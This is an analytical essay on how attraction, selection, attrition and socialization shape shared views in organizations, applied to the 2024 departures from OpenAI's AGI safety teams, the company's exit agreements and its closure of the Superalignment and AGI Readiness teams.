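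Jackson, Brett and colleagues (1991), in *Some Differences Make a Difference*, studied people's backgrounds instead of their personalities. They followed the top management teams of 93 American bank holding companies from 1985 to 1988. For each of 625 executives, they calculated how much the executive differed from teammates in age, length of service, level of education, degree subject, college, military service and experience outside finance. Colleagues can't change what degree someone has, so most similarities in these traits could not have come from socialization.

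About a third of the executives left their teams within three years. Executives were more likely to leave if they differed from their teammates in education, degree subject or experience outside finance. Dissimilarity accounted for 4% of the variance in who left, after allowing for age. Apart from age, the attributes themselves did not predict leaving. An advanced degree, for instance, made leaving more likely only when it made the person different from their teammates. This supports Schneider's claim that fit matters, rather than the simpler idea that certain kinds of people change jobs often.

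For whole teams, variety in members' backgrounds accounted for 22% of the variance in turnover rates. This overstates the effect, since seven measures of variety in 93 teams would account for about 8% by chance. Team rates also average out much of the chance variation in individual careers, which raises the percentage. Jackson and colleagues pointed out that a varied team might be uncomfortable for all its members, so that typical members leave as readily as unusual ones and turnover doesn't make the team's members more alike. The researchers also could not separate resignations from dismissals, or confirm that everyone who left a team had left the company.

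People may also leave because they feel different from their colleagues, whether or not they are. In two field studies, *Perceived deep-level dissimilarity* found that this feeling affected job attitudes, withdrawal from work and turnover beyond the effects of actual differences. A safety researcher who doubted the lab's strategy and believed that everyone else supported it might therefore resign even if half the team privately shared those doubts.

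### Three South Korean companies

Oh and colleagues tried to measure attraction, selection and attrition separately, and to see how their effects accumulate. They tracked the personalities and careers of employees at a manufacturer, a bank and a pharmaceutical company in South Korea, according to *Do Birds of a Feather Fly to Work Together?*, an article from the Fox School of Business at the university where three of the researchers worked. They measured the Big Five traits in several waves, using more than one questionnaire.

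They asked how much each step narrowed the range of personalities inside a company and how much it made the companies differ from one another. A step can have one effect without much of the other. Suppose bold people tend to apply to the bank and cautious people to the drug company, but both groups of applicants are still varied. Attraction has made the companies different without making either very uniform. If each company then hires people from the middle of its own pool, selection narrows the range inside each company.

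The results showed that, over time and to varying degrees, each company's staff became more alike and the companies became more different from one another. Selection contributed most to the first change and attraction to the second, so attrition was not the main cause of either. Staff became more alike mainly in extraversion, while the companies grew apart mainly in neuroticism.

It makes sense that hiring would narrow the range more than departures do. A company that accepts one applicant in ten turns away 90% of the pool at once. If a tenth of the remaining hires left each year, losing 90% of an intake would take about 22 years. Departures could have the larger effect at a lab that loses half a team within months.

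The result for extraversion could have another explanation. Interviewers at most companies may favour outgoing applicants, which would make each workforce more uniform without matching applicants to particular employers. In Schneider's model, by contrast, firms choose people who resemble their own staff. Similarly, an AI lab might hire for skill in machine learning and end up with a narrow range of backgrounds, without screening applicants for their views on its strategy.

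The study is the most direct test of the whole cycle, but it covers three companies in one country. Ranking the steps also doesn't show how large their effects are, since even the largest may be small. For safety staff, the ranking suggests examining hiring first, then departures. If it holds for opinions as well as personalities, new hires will already agree with their lab more than the applicants it rejected do.

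### Occupation or employer

Colleagues may be alike partly because they do the same kind of work. Accountants at one firm, for example, might resemble accountants elsewhere as closely as they resemble one another. Satterwhite, Fleenor and colleagues (2009), in *A case for homogeneity of personality at the occupational level*, compared 6,582 people in eight occupations and eight organizations. People were relatively alike within organizations, and more alike within occupations. The European replication cites two earlier studies that also found a larger overall effect for a person's occupation or job than for the organization.

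The evidence about industry is less consistent. Controlling for industry cut the American estimate from 24% to 16%. In the European data, knowing a manager's industry did not improve predictions of personality that already accounted for the organization. The organization still had an effect in both studies, so occupation and industry probably explain only some of the similarity inside firms.

*The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations* (Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy, 2025) examines how occupations come to contain similar people. It uses a German survey that measured the same people's personalities several times between 2005 and 2017. Each period studied included between 6,150 and 11,607 workers. For every pair of workers, the researchers added up the differences between the two workers' answers to 15 questions, which gave a distance from 0 (identical answers) to 90.

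They found evidence for joining, leaving and socialization, but all the effects were tiny:

- **Joining:** People with similar personalities entered similar occupations. Even so, differences in personality, age and gender together explained at most 0.3% of the variance in how far apart two people's new occupations were.
- **Leaving:** From 2005 to 2009, two people who stayed in the same occupation had started 22.85 points apart on average. A stayer and a leaver had started 22.90 points apart. The largest gap in any period was 0.35 points.
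- **Socialization:** People who stayed in the same occupation for the whole period ended up about 0.3 to 0.5 points closer than people in very different occupations, after allowing for how far apart they had started.

The differences for leaving were statistically significant mainly because there were so many pairs, over a million in some periods. The test also treated the pairs as independent, although each person belonged to many of them. The figures for leaving and socialization are not strictly comparable, but they give no reason to think that leaving did more than socialization to make people alike. The leavers had changed occupation, but not necessarily employer.

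The importance of occupation is consistent with Schneider's model, since people also choose professions and leave those that suit them badly. Much of the sorting may therefore happen before anyone applies to a particular firm. Safety researchers at universities and non-profits may be just as worried about AI as those at the labs. If so, agreement among a lab's staff that AI is dangerous is weak evidence of the lab's own effect on them.

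Occupation is a weaker explanation for why safety staff agree that their own lab should be at the frontier, because people who do similar work elsewhere can reject that view. A useful test would compare safety researchers inside and outside the labs. If both groups were equally worried about AI but only the insiders supported building it, the difference would have to come from something connected with the employer.

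### What the effects imply for a lab

The studies of leaving give a rough idea of how much attrition can raise agreement when misfits are somewhat more likely to go. In the hypothetical team of 30 described earlier, 18 people support the lab's strategy, 12 doubt it, and 14 of the 30 leave. If doubt predicted departure as well as dissimilarity did among the bank executives, it would explain 4% of the variance in who left. About 39% of the supporters and 59% of the doubters would then leave, and support in the remaining team of 16 would be about 69%, up from 60% in the original team.

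In history A, where 11 of the 12 doubters left and support reached 94%, opinion accounted for 54% of the variance in who left, more than 13 times the figure for the bank executives. Attrition could therefore produce near-unanimity in a couple of years only if disagreement about strategy drove people out much more strongly than differences in background usually do. Otherwise, the lab would reach near-unanimity that quickly only if it hired people who already agreed or if some of those who stayed changed their minds.

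Disagreement about strategy might well be enough to make people leave. An introvert can work happily for years beside extraverts, but a researcher who thinks the company is endangering the public has a reason to object to the job itself. Bretz and Dreher suggested studying attitudes, values and interests, because homogeneity is more likely on dimensions that apply to both a person and an organization. A lab has a strategy that its employees can share or reject, but it doesn't obviously have a level of sociability.

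There is some evidence that values follow the same pattern as personality. *Embedding Leader Characteristics* (2005) examined both among 467 employees of 32 organizations, and found that people in the same organization were relatively alike and that their shared profile was related to the chief executive's. This fits Schneider's account of founders who gather similar people around them. But values change more easily than personality, so the employees may have adopted their chief executive's values after being hired.

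## Studies that separate leaving from changing one's mind

To find out whether employees picked up their chief executive's values on the job, researchers need a panel study, which follows the same people over time. They have to question people before they start work and keep questioning them afterwards, including those who leave.

A panel study of a frontier lab's safety staff would have these steps:

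1. Before recruits start work, ask them privately whether AI could cause a catastrophe, whether the lab should be at the frontier and whether its safeguards are adequate. If possible, ask the applicants the lab rejected too.
2. Repeat the questions every few months, and keep asking people who leave.
3. Compare what the leavers and the stayers thought at the start.
4. Compare what the stayers think now with what they thought at the start.
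5. Ask safety researchers elsewhere the same questions, because an alarming new model might change minds everywhere.

Comparing leavers with stayers gives the exit term in the decomposition described earlier, while the change among stayers is the difference between their earlier and later views.

Even in principle, this design has limits. People answer the same question differently on different days, so a few apparent conversions will be noise, but small teams are a bigger problem. If 14 members of a team of 30 leave, initial support among leavers and stayers would have to differ by about 35 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A panel study would therefore detect a purge of doubters, as in history A, but could easily miss a moderate tendency for doubters to leave. It also would not show why the stayers changed their minds. To separate persuasion from socialization,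 a researcher would have to ask people for their reasons or run an experiment.

Psychologists who study how well people fit their employers have used parts of this design. De Cooman, De Gieter and colleagues (2009), in *Person–organization fit*, set out to test socialization and the ASA model together. Cooper-Thomas, van Vianen and Anderson (2004), in *Changes in person*, measured how well newcomers' values matched their organization's when they joined and again four months later. They also measured how well newcomers felt they fitted in. The two measures can differ, because a new safety researcher might soon feel at home among colleagues without having changed their mind about the lab's strategy.

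### What people believe before they join

Armies are a good place to study both selection and socialization, because soldiers choose a distinctive job and the military deliberately tries to change them. According to *Distinctive Military Attitudes among U.S. Enlistees, 1976-1997* (2000), American military personnel are above average in patriotism, nationalism, conservatism and traditionalism. Patriotic people may be more eager to enlist, or service may make people more patriotic.

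Chatagnier and Klingler (2023), in *Would You Like to Know More?*, study the same question in veterans. Research from the Vietnam War era suggested that veterans' political attitudes were much like everyone else's, but more recent studies suggest they may now differ. The United States drafted many of its soldiers until 1973 and has relied on volunteers since. A difference that emerged only after the draft ended would fit self-selection, although American politics changed in many other ways over the same period.

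Selection alone doesn't always explain differences found on the first day. Someone who hopes to become an officer may adopt officers' attitudes years before enlisting. Similarly, a student who wants to work at an AI lab may spend years reading essays by its researchers and talking to people who admire them. In a survey on the first day of work, this student would be counted as a supporter who chose the lab, even though much of that support came from hearing the lab's arguments before the first day.

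### Economics students

There is some unusually good evidence on whether economics attracts selfish people or makes them selfish. Economic theory often assumes that people pursue their own interests, and critics worry that students learn to do the same. Frey and Meier (2003), in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, tested this at the University of Zurich. Each semester, every student had to decide whether to give about $4 to a fund that lent money to needy students and about $3 to another that supported foreign students. Frey and Meier analysed 96,783 decisions by 28,586 students over five semesters.

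Economics students gave to at least one fund 61.8% of the time, compared with 68.7% for other students. Students made their first decision before attending any lectures, and 68.0% of economics students gave then, compared with 72.8% of the others. About two-thirds of the gap therefore existed from the start.

Comparing beginners with advanced students would have suggested that teaching had a large effect. Economics students gave 67% of the time in the first stage of their degree, which takes about two years, but only 56% in the next stage. Other students hardly differed between the stages (71% and 70%).

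However, the advanced students were not a fair sample of the beginners. Many students fail the exam between the two stages, and most of those who pass choose business economics over political economics (what Americans call economics). The future business students were already less generous in the first stage, when 61% of them gave, compared with 73% of future political economists. The political economists went on to study the most economic theory.

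By a rough calculation, this sorting accounts for less than half of the 11-point drop between the stages. Frey and Meier therefore also compared students with their earlier selves, using the 7,129 students who had changed their decision at least once. Progress through an economics degree had no statistically reliable effect on giving. They concluded that selfish students choose business economics and that teaching doesn't make them selfish. The first claim is better supported, because the estimate of teaching's effect was too imprecise to rule out a moderate decline in generosity.

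A lab could make the same mistake if it compared its senior safety staff with its recruits. It might conclude that its arguments had changed people's minds, when the difference in views came from who had stayed or whom it had promoted.

Frey and Meier also found that students from high schools that specialized in economics were 3.9 percentage points less likely to give. They could not tell from the university's records whether the schools had taught these students to be less generous or less generous children had chosen those schools.

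An argument can still change behaviour quickly if it bears directly on a decision. Frey and Meier cite a Canadian experiment in which the political scientists André Blais and Robert Young gave students a 10-to-12-minute talk on an economic model of voting. The model implies that a single vote is very unlikely to affect the result. The talk reduced their turnout by 7 percentage points. The case for a lab's strategy is more like this talk than like an economics degree, because it is an argument about whether to do a specific thing. Persuasion may therefore matter more at a lab than it did in Zurich.

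### Civil servants under a new president

Students don't usually drop out because they disagree with whoever runs the university. Civil servants are more like safety staff whose lab has changed course, because an election can put someone whose aims they oppose in charge of their work.

*Executive Control and Turnover in the Senior Executive Service*, by Doherty, Lewis and Limbocker, is the study closest to the panel design. The Senior Executive Service is a corps of about 7,000 managers, nearly all of them career officials, who work just below the president's main appointees. Doherty and colleagues took 821 of these career officials who had described their political views in a survey in late 2014, and followed them through personnel records and staff directories from March 2015 to July 2017.

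During that time, 285 of the executives left. Liberals became more likely to leave than conservatives only after Donald Trump won the 2016 election, which makes it unlikely that they were simply more restless. Liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to have had an outside job offer, so better opportunities elsewhere probably don't explain the difference either. The survey came two years before the election, so the executives could not have adjusted their answers to justify resigning later.

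Some of those who left may not have left freely. Doherty and colleagues describe how administrations have sidelined officials by transferring them to unwelcome jobs or leaving them out of decisions. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an official resigned on principle or because managers made the job unbearable, and the same is true of a researcher at a lab.

The departures could not have made the group uniform. About 38% of the executives in the survey called themselves liberal to some degree, and 75 people left between December 2016 and July 2017. Even if all 75 had been liberals, liberals would still have made up about 30% of those who remained.

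Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2021), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, examined far more people and found much less sorting. They matched the personnel records of 1.26 million federal employees to voter registration data and compared exits around the three changes of president from Bill Clinton to Trump. Career civil servants of the losing party were no more likely to leave than those of the winning party. Democrats made up about half of the civil service under every president from 1997 to 2019.

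The two results are compatible because senior executives make up less than 1% of the civil service. Someone who processes benefit claims may do much the same work under any president, but senior executives have to carry out a new president's policies and may lose influence over them.

*Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) found a similar difference between ranks in the records of 3.5 million employees from 1988 to 2011. In the first year of a new presidency, the share of senior executives who left rose from about 7.7% to 9.3%, or roughly 110 extra departures. The rate for staff as a whole did not rise. Managers just below the senior executives were slightly less likely to leave than usual, perhaps because vacancies above them offered a chance of promotion.

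Bolton and colleagues compared agencies because they didn't know how individual employees voted. They counted a liberal agency under a Republican president, or a conservative one under a Democrat, as a mismatch. Mismatch raised departures among senior executives by about half a percentage point a year on average. The effect was concentrated in a president's first three years, then faded and reversed. One explanation they offer is that the people who could not work with the administration had left by then, and more compatible people had replaced them.

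Even the least favourable circumstances had a limited effect. Over three years that included a change of president, about 26% of senior executives left government if their agency was both mismatched and a low priority for the president, compared with a baseline of about 20%.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was an exception to the general stability. Spenkuch and colleagues found that exits there rose significantly in the last quarter of Obama's presidency and the first quarter of Trump's, but not around the other two changes of president. Trump had campaigned against much of the agency's work. People who join an environmental regulator usually care about the environment, so a president who wants less regulation threatens their reason for taking the job.

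### When managers can dismiss people freely

Federal employees have strong legal protection against dismissal, which may explain why so few left. But even in some American states that removed such protection, employees did not clearly leave along party lines. *Partisan Departures from the Administrative States* (Goehring, 2024) studied five Mississippi agencies that the state temporarily exempted from its civil service rules between 2014 and 2020. Dismissals rose by 5 to 10 percentage points in the first six months. Republicans controlled the state government, but Democrats were no more likely to leave than Republicans.

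The longest-serving employees were the most likely to leave. The exemptions mostly followed scandals or policy failures, and Goehring suggests that managers wanted to remove the employees most attached to the old way of doing things. If so, the disagreement that mattered was about how to run the agency, and party registration was a poor measure of it.

If something similar happened at a lab after a change of direction, those who left would be the people who remembered the earlier policy. The remaining staff might support the new policy because they had joined after it began. Schneider expected most people who leave to do so soon after joining, but a change of direction can reverse that pattern.

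*Service First* examines Florida, which removed tenure protection from more than 16,000 mid-level government jobs in 2001. Overall departures rose about 18 months later, but influential employees in agencies politically distant from Governor Jeb Bush were no more likely to leave. In the state's education department, however, affected employees were about five times as likely to leave in the month before Bush took control of it. Education was central to Bush's plans, as environmental regulation was to Trump's. In both cases, people seem to have left because they expected conflict, before the new leader had changed much.

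### People who disagree and stay

Far more people think about leaving than leave. In a survey reported in Government Executive's *Who Is Most Likely to Leave Government During the First Year* (2017), one in four federal employees said they were at least considering leaving because of Trump's election, but departures did not reach that level.

A researcher interviewed for the same article described four ways civil servants respond to a new administration. Some quit in protest, some keep quiet and wait for it to end, some stay because they hope to act as a check on the president, and some are enthusiastic. Only the enthusiasts agree with the new leadership, but an outsider who counted only resignations could not tell them apart from the others who stayed.

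People who disagree with their leaders but stay can do worse work. Spenkuch and colleagues compared how the same 7,202 procurement officers, who manage government contracts, performed under different presidents. When the president belonged to the other party, cost overruns on an officer's contracts were about 8% larger than the average overrun. Survey evidence suggested that lower motivation was the reason. This is indirect evidence that many of these officers had not adopted the president's views, since those who had would have no political reason to lose motivation.

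Studies of the civil service measure who left much better than they measure who changed their mind. Doherty and colleagues used political views from a single survey, and Spenkuch and colleagues had one record of each person's party. Neither study would have detected a liberal executive coming to admire Trump.

### Paying people to leave

The American civil service has changed greatly since these researchers collected their data. Pew Research Center (2026) counted 348,219 people who left federal employment in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. The career Senior Executive Service shrank by 30% in the first year of Trump's second term, according to Partnership for Public Service's *The Politicization of Federal Leadership*. Anyone relying on the older studies would badly underestimate how quickly a determined leader can change a workforce.

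Hiring changed too. *President Trump and the Federal Personnel System* (Lewis, 2026) describes how the administration tried to have applicants write short essays about their favourite Trump executive order and how they would advance the president's priorities. This is an unusually open way to select for agreement. If the new civil servants support the president more than the old ones did, departures will explain only part of the difference.

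Many of those who left had accepted money to leave. Partnership for Public Service's *More Than 150,000 Federal Workers Accepted Trump's Resignation Incentives* reports that about 154,000 employees took the administration's offers. That is roughly 6.7% of the workforce at the end of 2024. Some presumably objected to the president. Others were close to retirement, or feared losing their jobs anyway because the administration was also dismissing people.

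Two technology companies made similar offers after disputes about politics at work. In September 2020 Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, announced that the company would not engage with social and political causes unrelated to its mission. He offered at least four months' pay to anyone who wanted to leave as a result, and about 60 people, or 5% of the staff, accepted. In April 2021 the founders of Basecamp, a small software company, banned political discussion on its internal channels and offered up to six months' pay to employees who chose to leave. About a third of its nearly 60 employees left.

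These cases are rough natural experiments because each company announced a contested policy on a known date and made leaving easier for all employees at once by offering them money. But nobody had recorded what the employees thought beforehand, and there was no similar company without such a policy to compare them with. Some of those who took the money were probably planning to leave anyway. Departures could have raised support for the policy by at most 5 percentage points at Coinbase and about 33 at Basecamp, according to the formula for the exit term.

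The packages were similar in size, so they don't explain why the shares were so different. Several other things may:

- **Stock:** Coinbase was about six months away from a stock market listing, and people who left gave up shares they had not yet earned. Basecamp's staff had no comparable windfall in prospect.
- **The dispute itself:** Basecamp's ban followed an internal argument about a list of customers' names that some employees had found amusing. Many of the staff had taken part in the argument, and a tense company-wide meeting came shortly before many of the resignations.
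- **Size:** In a company of 60, everyone knows several of the people who are leaving. Each resignation makes the next one easier, and makes staying lonelier for anyone who agrees with the leavers.
- **The job market:** Software companies were hiring more eagerly in the spring of 2021 than in the first autumn of the pandemic.

Two companies are too few to show how much each of these factors contributed. A safety team at a frontier lab could resemble either company. Its members may hold valuable stock, as at Coinbase, but they may also work in a small group where everyone knows who has resigned and why.

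### Which workplaces are most like a lab

Selection was the main explanation for the difference between economics students and others, and it was the larger influence in the South Korean companies described earlier. Disagreement usually drove few people out, though the effect was noticeable when new leaders threatened an organization's purpose or when the people who disagreed had senior jobs. Changes of mind are harder to rank because few researchers looked for them properly. *Enculturation Trajectories*, a study of a technology firm's emails, shows that many employees adapt to their colleagues after they join, at least in how they write. A ranking based on the civil service studies would put changes of mind last only because those studies could not measure them.

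Coinbase is probably the closest match to a frontier lab in pay. Frontier labs compete for researchers with high salaries and stock, so someone who leaves early may give up a lot of money, which should keep some doubters in their jobs. Senior civil servants have a different reason to wait, a government pension, but about half of the executives in the study by Doherty and colleagues were already eligible to retire and so would have lost little money by leaving in protest.

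The EPA is a closer comparison to AI labs than Coinbase or Basecamp when it comes to conflicts over mission. The disputes at the two companies were about whether employees should discuss politics at work, and someone could dislike the new rules while still believing in the product. EPA staff faced a president who opposed the agency's central task. Safety staff would be in a similar position if they came to believe that their lab was making AI more dangerous.

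A lab is more like Basecamp than like the government in how easily its staff can move to another job. An experienced machine-learning researcher can usually find another well-paid job, whereas an expert in water regulation may have few alternatives that offer the same influence. The exception is a researcher who wants to study the most advanced models but may object to the same strategy at every lab that trains them.

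These comparisons suggest that attrition at a lab will vary a lot over time. As long as a lab does roughly what its staff expected when they joined, most people who object to its strategy will never have applied, and few will leave over it. If its leaders change or appear to abandon a commitment, many people may leave within months, as at Basecamp, and the most senior safety staff may be among the first to go. A researcher who averaged departures over several years could miss such an episode, even if it accounted for most of the dissenters the lab ever lost.

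## Departures from OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI went through an episode like this in 2024. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Fortune that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that only about 16 remained. OpenAI exists to build AGI, which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

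By the exit-term formula, losing 14 of 30 people could have raised support for the lab's strategy by anywhere from 0 to 47 percentage points. The public record of who left and why narrows this range less than headlines at the time suggested.

### The count

*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) took the figures from an interview with Kokotajlo, who knew the group well but was not a neutral observer. He joined OpenAI in 2022, resigned in April 2024 (Fortune, 2024; some reports give the wrong year), and by August was one of the company's best-known critics. He still had friends working on AGI safety there, so his information was probably fairly current. But he gave Fortune round numbers rather than a list of the 30, and the article does not say whether the 16 included recent recruits.

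An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about AI's risks was crucial. The spokesperson did not confirm or dispute the count in the response.

The group consists of OpenAI safety staff trying to ensure that a future AGI would not cause a catastrophe. It excludes those who work on the safety of the company's current models, for instance by stopping them from writing malware.

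The names in press reports offer a rough check. Goldman lists ten leavers:

- the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, who together led the "Superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people;
- the co-founder John Schulman;
- Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Todor Markov and Yuri Burda.

Kokotajlo is the eleventh named leaver. Two lists from May 2024 add five more. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* includes Cullen O'Keefe, William Saunders, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI*, leaves out O'Keefe, who worked on policy and law, and adds Ryan Lowe. That makes 16 named leavers. With 16 people remaining, the original group would have numbered 32, so Kokotajlo's "about 30" looks right, give or take a few people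 whose membership is debatable.

Some of these people would have left anyway. Obsolete's *End of an Era* tracked 29 people who had worked at OpenAI and co-written at least one of four papers from 2019 and 2020. Only five were still at OpenAI in October 2024, which implies that about 30% left each year. At that rate, a group of 30 would lose about six people in eight months, less than half the number Kokotajlo reported. The comparison is crude because several of the 29 left together to found Anthropic, reportedly after a dispute about safety (which Anthropic denies), so the "normal" rate already includes some dissent.

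### Reasons for leaving

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, resigned in October 2024, and Rosie Campbell, who worked on his team, left at the end of the year. The table sorts all 18 people by what they or OpenAI said in public.

| Public explanation | Who | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with OpenAI's priorities or lost trust in its leaders | Leike, Kokotajlo, Saunders | 3 |
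| Gave no reported reason at the time, but criticized OpenAI later | Wu, Markov | 2 |
| Dismissed | Aschenbrenner, Izmailov | 2 |
| Mixed or other reasons, such as a new project or the closure of a team | Sutskever, Schulman, Lowe, O'Keefe, Brundage, Campbell | 6 |
| No reported reason | Bills, Burda, Burns, Kirchner, Uesato | 5 |

Only three of the 18 clearly attributed their resignation to disagreement. Leike, the most explicit, wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. His case fits attrition well because he had made the argument inside the company before he resigned.

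According to The Decoder, Kokotajlo joined OpenAI with substantial hope that it would behave more responsibly as it approached AGI, but gradually lost trust in its leaders. A survey in 2022 might therefore have counted him as a supporter, although he had doubts by the time he left.

Saunders resigned in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when asked why, so anyone classifying the departures in March would have put him in the last row of the table. That summer he compared OpenAI to the company that built the Titanic and said he had quit because he didn't want to work for it.

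OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner says that he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers, and that managers resented his warnings to the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that it dismissed him over those warnings. If Aschenbrenner is right, his dismissal removed a critic from the company, as a resignation would have.

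The mixed cases are harder to interpret. Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 but changed his mind within days. When he left six months later, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. Schulman said he was leaving to concentrate on alignment research (making AI systems do what people intend), and that a lack of support for it at OpenAI was not the reason.

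Brundage said he left because he wanted to publish freely and be independent, and because he thought people dismiss warnings about AI as hype when they come from the industry. He said OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had "become too much", though he considered some limits reasonable. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, adds that OpenAI had narrowed Brundage's job over the years and had just moved his economics researchers to a new boss. Meyer suggests the move may have finally prompted him to leave, but Brundage never said so.

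These reasons allow a rough estimate of how much the departures could have raised agreement. Of the 16 people who had left by August, at least six were critics of how OpenAI handled safety or security: Leike, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Wu, Markov and Aschenbrenner. Assuming that 60% of those who stayed had supported the company's approach from the start, the departures lowered agreement by about one point if those six were the only doubters who left, and raised it by 30 points if all 16 were doubters. The known reasons don't show whether agreement rose or fell, but it probably rose, since it is unlikely that everyone who kept quiet was content.

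### What the leavers objected to

Few of the critics said OpenAI should not be building frontier AI at all. Leike called the work inherently dangerous, but he wanted OpenAI to become a "safety-first AGI company" and told his former colleagues he was counting on them. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, but he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, and he encouraged people to keep working there. Aschenbrenner later argued that democracies must beat China to superhuman AI, which is close to the opposite of asking a leading American lab to stop.

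Most of these complaints concern the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards or the honesty of its leaders. The departures could therefore help explain why those who stayed trusted the company's safeguards and management. They are a much weaker explanation for any agreement that safety-minded people should work at frontier labs, since many of those who left apparently thought so too. Several, including Leike, Schulman and Markov, took jobs at Anthropic, another frontier lab.

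Kokotajlo went further than most, calling the race to build AGI reckless. He told Goldman that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI but not ready for its consequences. He suspected that others who had left felt the same, though he said he could not speak for all of them.

### Agreements that kept leavers quiet

The table would probably look different if OpenAI had not pressed departing employees to stay silent. Until May 2024, it asked them to sign an agreement that forbade them from ever criticizing the company. Even acknowledging the agreement would violate it, according to a Vox report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

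Departing employees who refused to sign the agreement risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. The blogger Hasnain quotes a termination letter that gave people 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their shares. Shares often made up most of what OpenAI's employees had earned, so some stood to lose millions of dollars. A California employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called it "egregious and unusual" for a company to threaten to take back vested equity.

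OpenAI had used these terms since at least 2019. Altman apologized after Vox revealed them. He said he had not known about the provision, but Gizmodo reported that leaked documents cast doubt on this, because he and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms. He also said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. That may be true, but departing employees could not have relied on it when they decided whether to sign.

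Kokotajlo refused. He resigned expecting to lose shares that he estimated made up at least 85% of his family's net worth, though he may have kept them in the end if OpenAI never cancelled anyone's shares. He still could not say everything, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined.

Under these terms, an employee with a moderate objection had good reason to sign, collect the shares and post a friendly farewell. Only someone who cared strongly about being able to speak, or could afford the loss, would refuse. The public critics of early 2024 were therefore probably a small and determined fraction of the leavers who had objections, and a polite farewell from that period, such as Sutskever's, is weak evidence of satisfaction.

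After the Vox report, OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity and told former employees it was releasing them from non-disparagement terms, except where both sides had agreed not to criticize each other. Some outsiders doubted that everyone had received the message. Ordinary confidentiality agreements stayed in force. When Kokotajlo and others issued a public warning in June 2024, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found their specific allegations thin and suggested that signed agreements might prevent them from saying more.

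After the change removed the threat, some former employees criticized OpenAI publicly. Wu left in July 2024 and told Vox two months later that OpenAI had reinterpreted its nonprofit mission to suit profit. Markov's reasons were unknown until April 2025, when 12 former employees, most of whom had worked in AI safety research or policy, asked to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In a sworn statement reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025), Markov called the company's charter a "smoke screen" that attracted and retained idealistic staff without restraining the company.

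He also accused Altman of lying to employees about the exit agreements, and inferred that Altman was probably lying about other important things. So at least one person came to distrust OpenAI partly because of exit terms meant to prevent criticism.

Five of the 16 people who had left by August still have no reported reason for leaving. Their silence is weaker evidence of hidden dissent now than it would have been under the old terms, and they may have had better offers. But a former employee who owns shares still loses money if the company does badly. Markov told Fortune that a large fraction of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot if Musk won.

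Obsolete suggests a less selfish motive for discretion. Someone who leaves OpenAI thinking its culture could still improve might avoid attacking it publicly. An attack would put pressure on the company, but it would also discourage other safety-minded people from applying, and they might want those people there when OpenAI builds AGI. Obsolete therefore allows that Brundage's mild farewell could have come from someone with serious worries or from someone with few.

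### Dissenters who stay because leaving is costly

If leaving is expensive, some people who fit badly stay, and the workforce remains more varied than Schneider's model predicts.

OpenAI's terms raised this cost mainly for people who wanted to leave and then speak. Someone content to leave quietly could sign and keep the shares they had earned, though they would give up shares due in later years. A researcher who wanted to resign only to warn the public had to either lose the earned shares or sign and stay silent, so staying to argue inside the company looked better by comparison.

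The hypothetical team described earlier has 18 supporters of the lab's strategy and 12 doubters. If leaving is easy, 4 supporters and 9 doubters go, and 82% of the remaining staff (14 of 17) are supporters. If leaving is harder and 5 of those 9 doubters stay, only 64% of the remaining staff (14 of 22) are supporters. But if those 5 claim to agree with the strategy, apparent support is 86% (19 of 22). An outsider would then see slightly more support than in the first case, even though real support is much lower.

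It is difficult to know how many people at OpenAI were silent dissenters. Kokotajlo was one for a while, at least as far as the public could tell. He told Goldman that he had begun to consider leaving before the board crisis of November 2023 and regretted not leaving sooner. For at least five months, OpenAI's safety staff included someone who doubted the company enough to think about quitting.

In his farewell message to his colleagues, which Obsolete published in full, Brundage wrote that some of them had told him they were sad to lose a person who was often willing to raise concerns. He took this to imply that they thought speaking up had serious negative consequences and that only some people were in a position to do it. He believed that people almost always overestimate those consequences, and told his colleagues that they had an obligation to speak up. If he read them correctly, some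 staff at OpenAI in late 2024 had concerns, did not voice them, and had relied on him to do it.

Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI. This effect could hide disagreement from outsiders even if employees argued freely among themselves.

### Closed teams

In 2024 OpenAI also closed two of the teams these people worked on. It had announced one of them, the Superalignment team, in July 2023, promising it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then and aiming to solve the alignment problem within four years. The team had about 20 members, according to thezvi, who cites an interview with Leike. Fortune later reported that the team never received the promised computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after its two leaders left. Some of the remaining members moved to other teams, where they could work on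 similar projects.

The AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for AGI, closed when Brundage left in October. Its economists went to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The other members dispersed, and some of their projects went to a new Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam.

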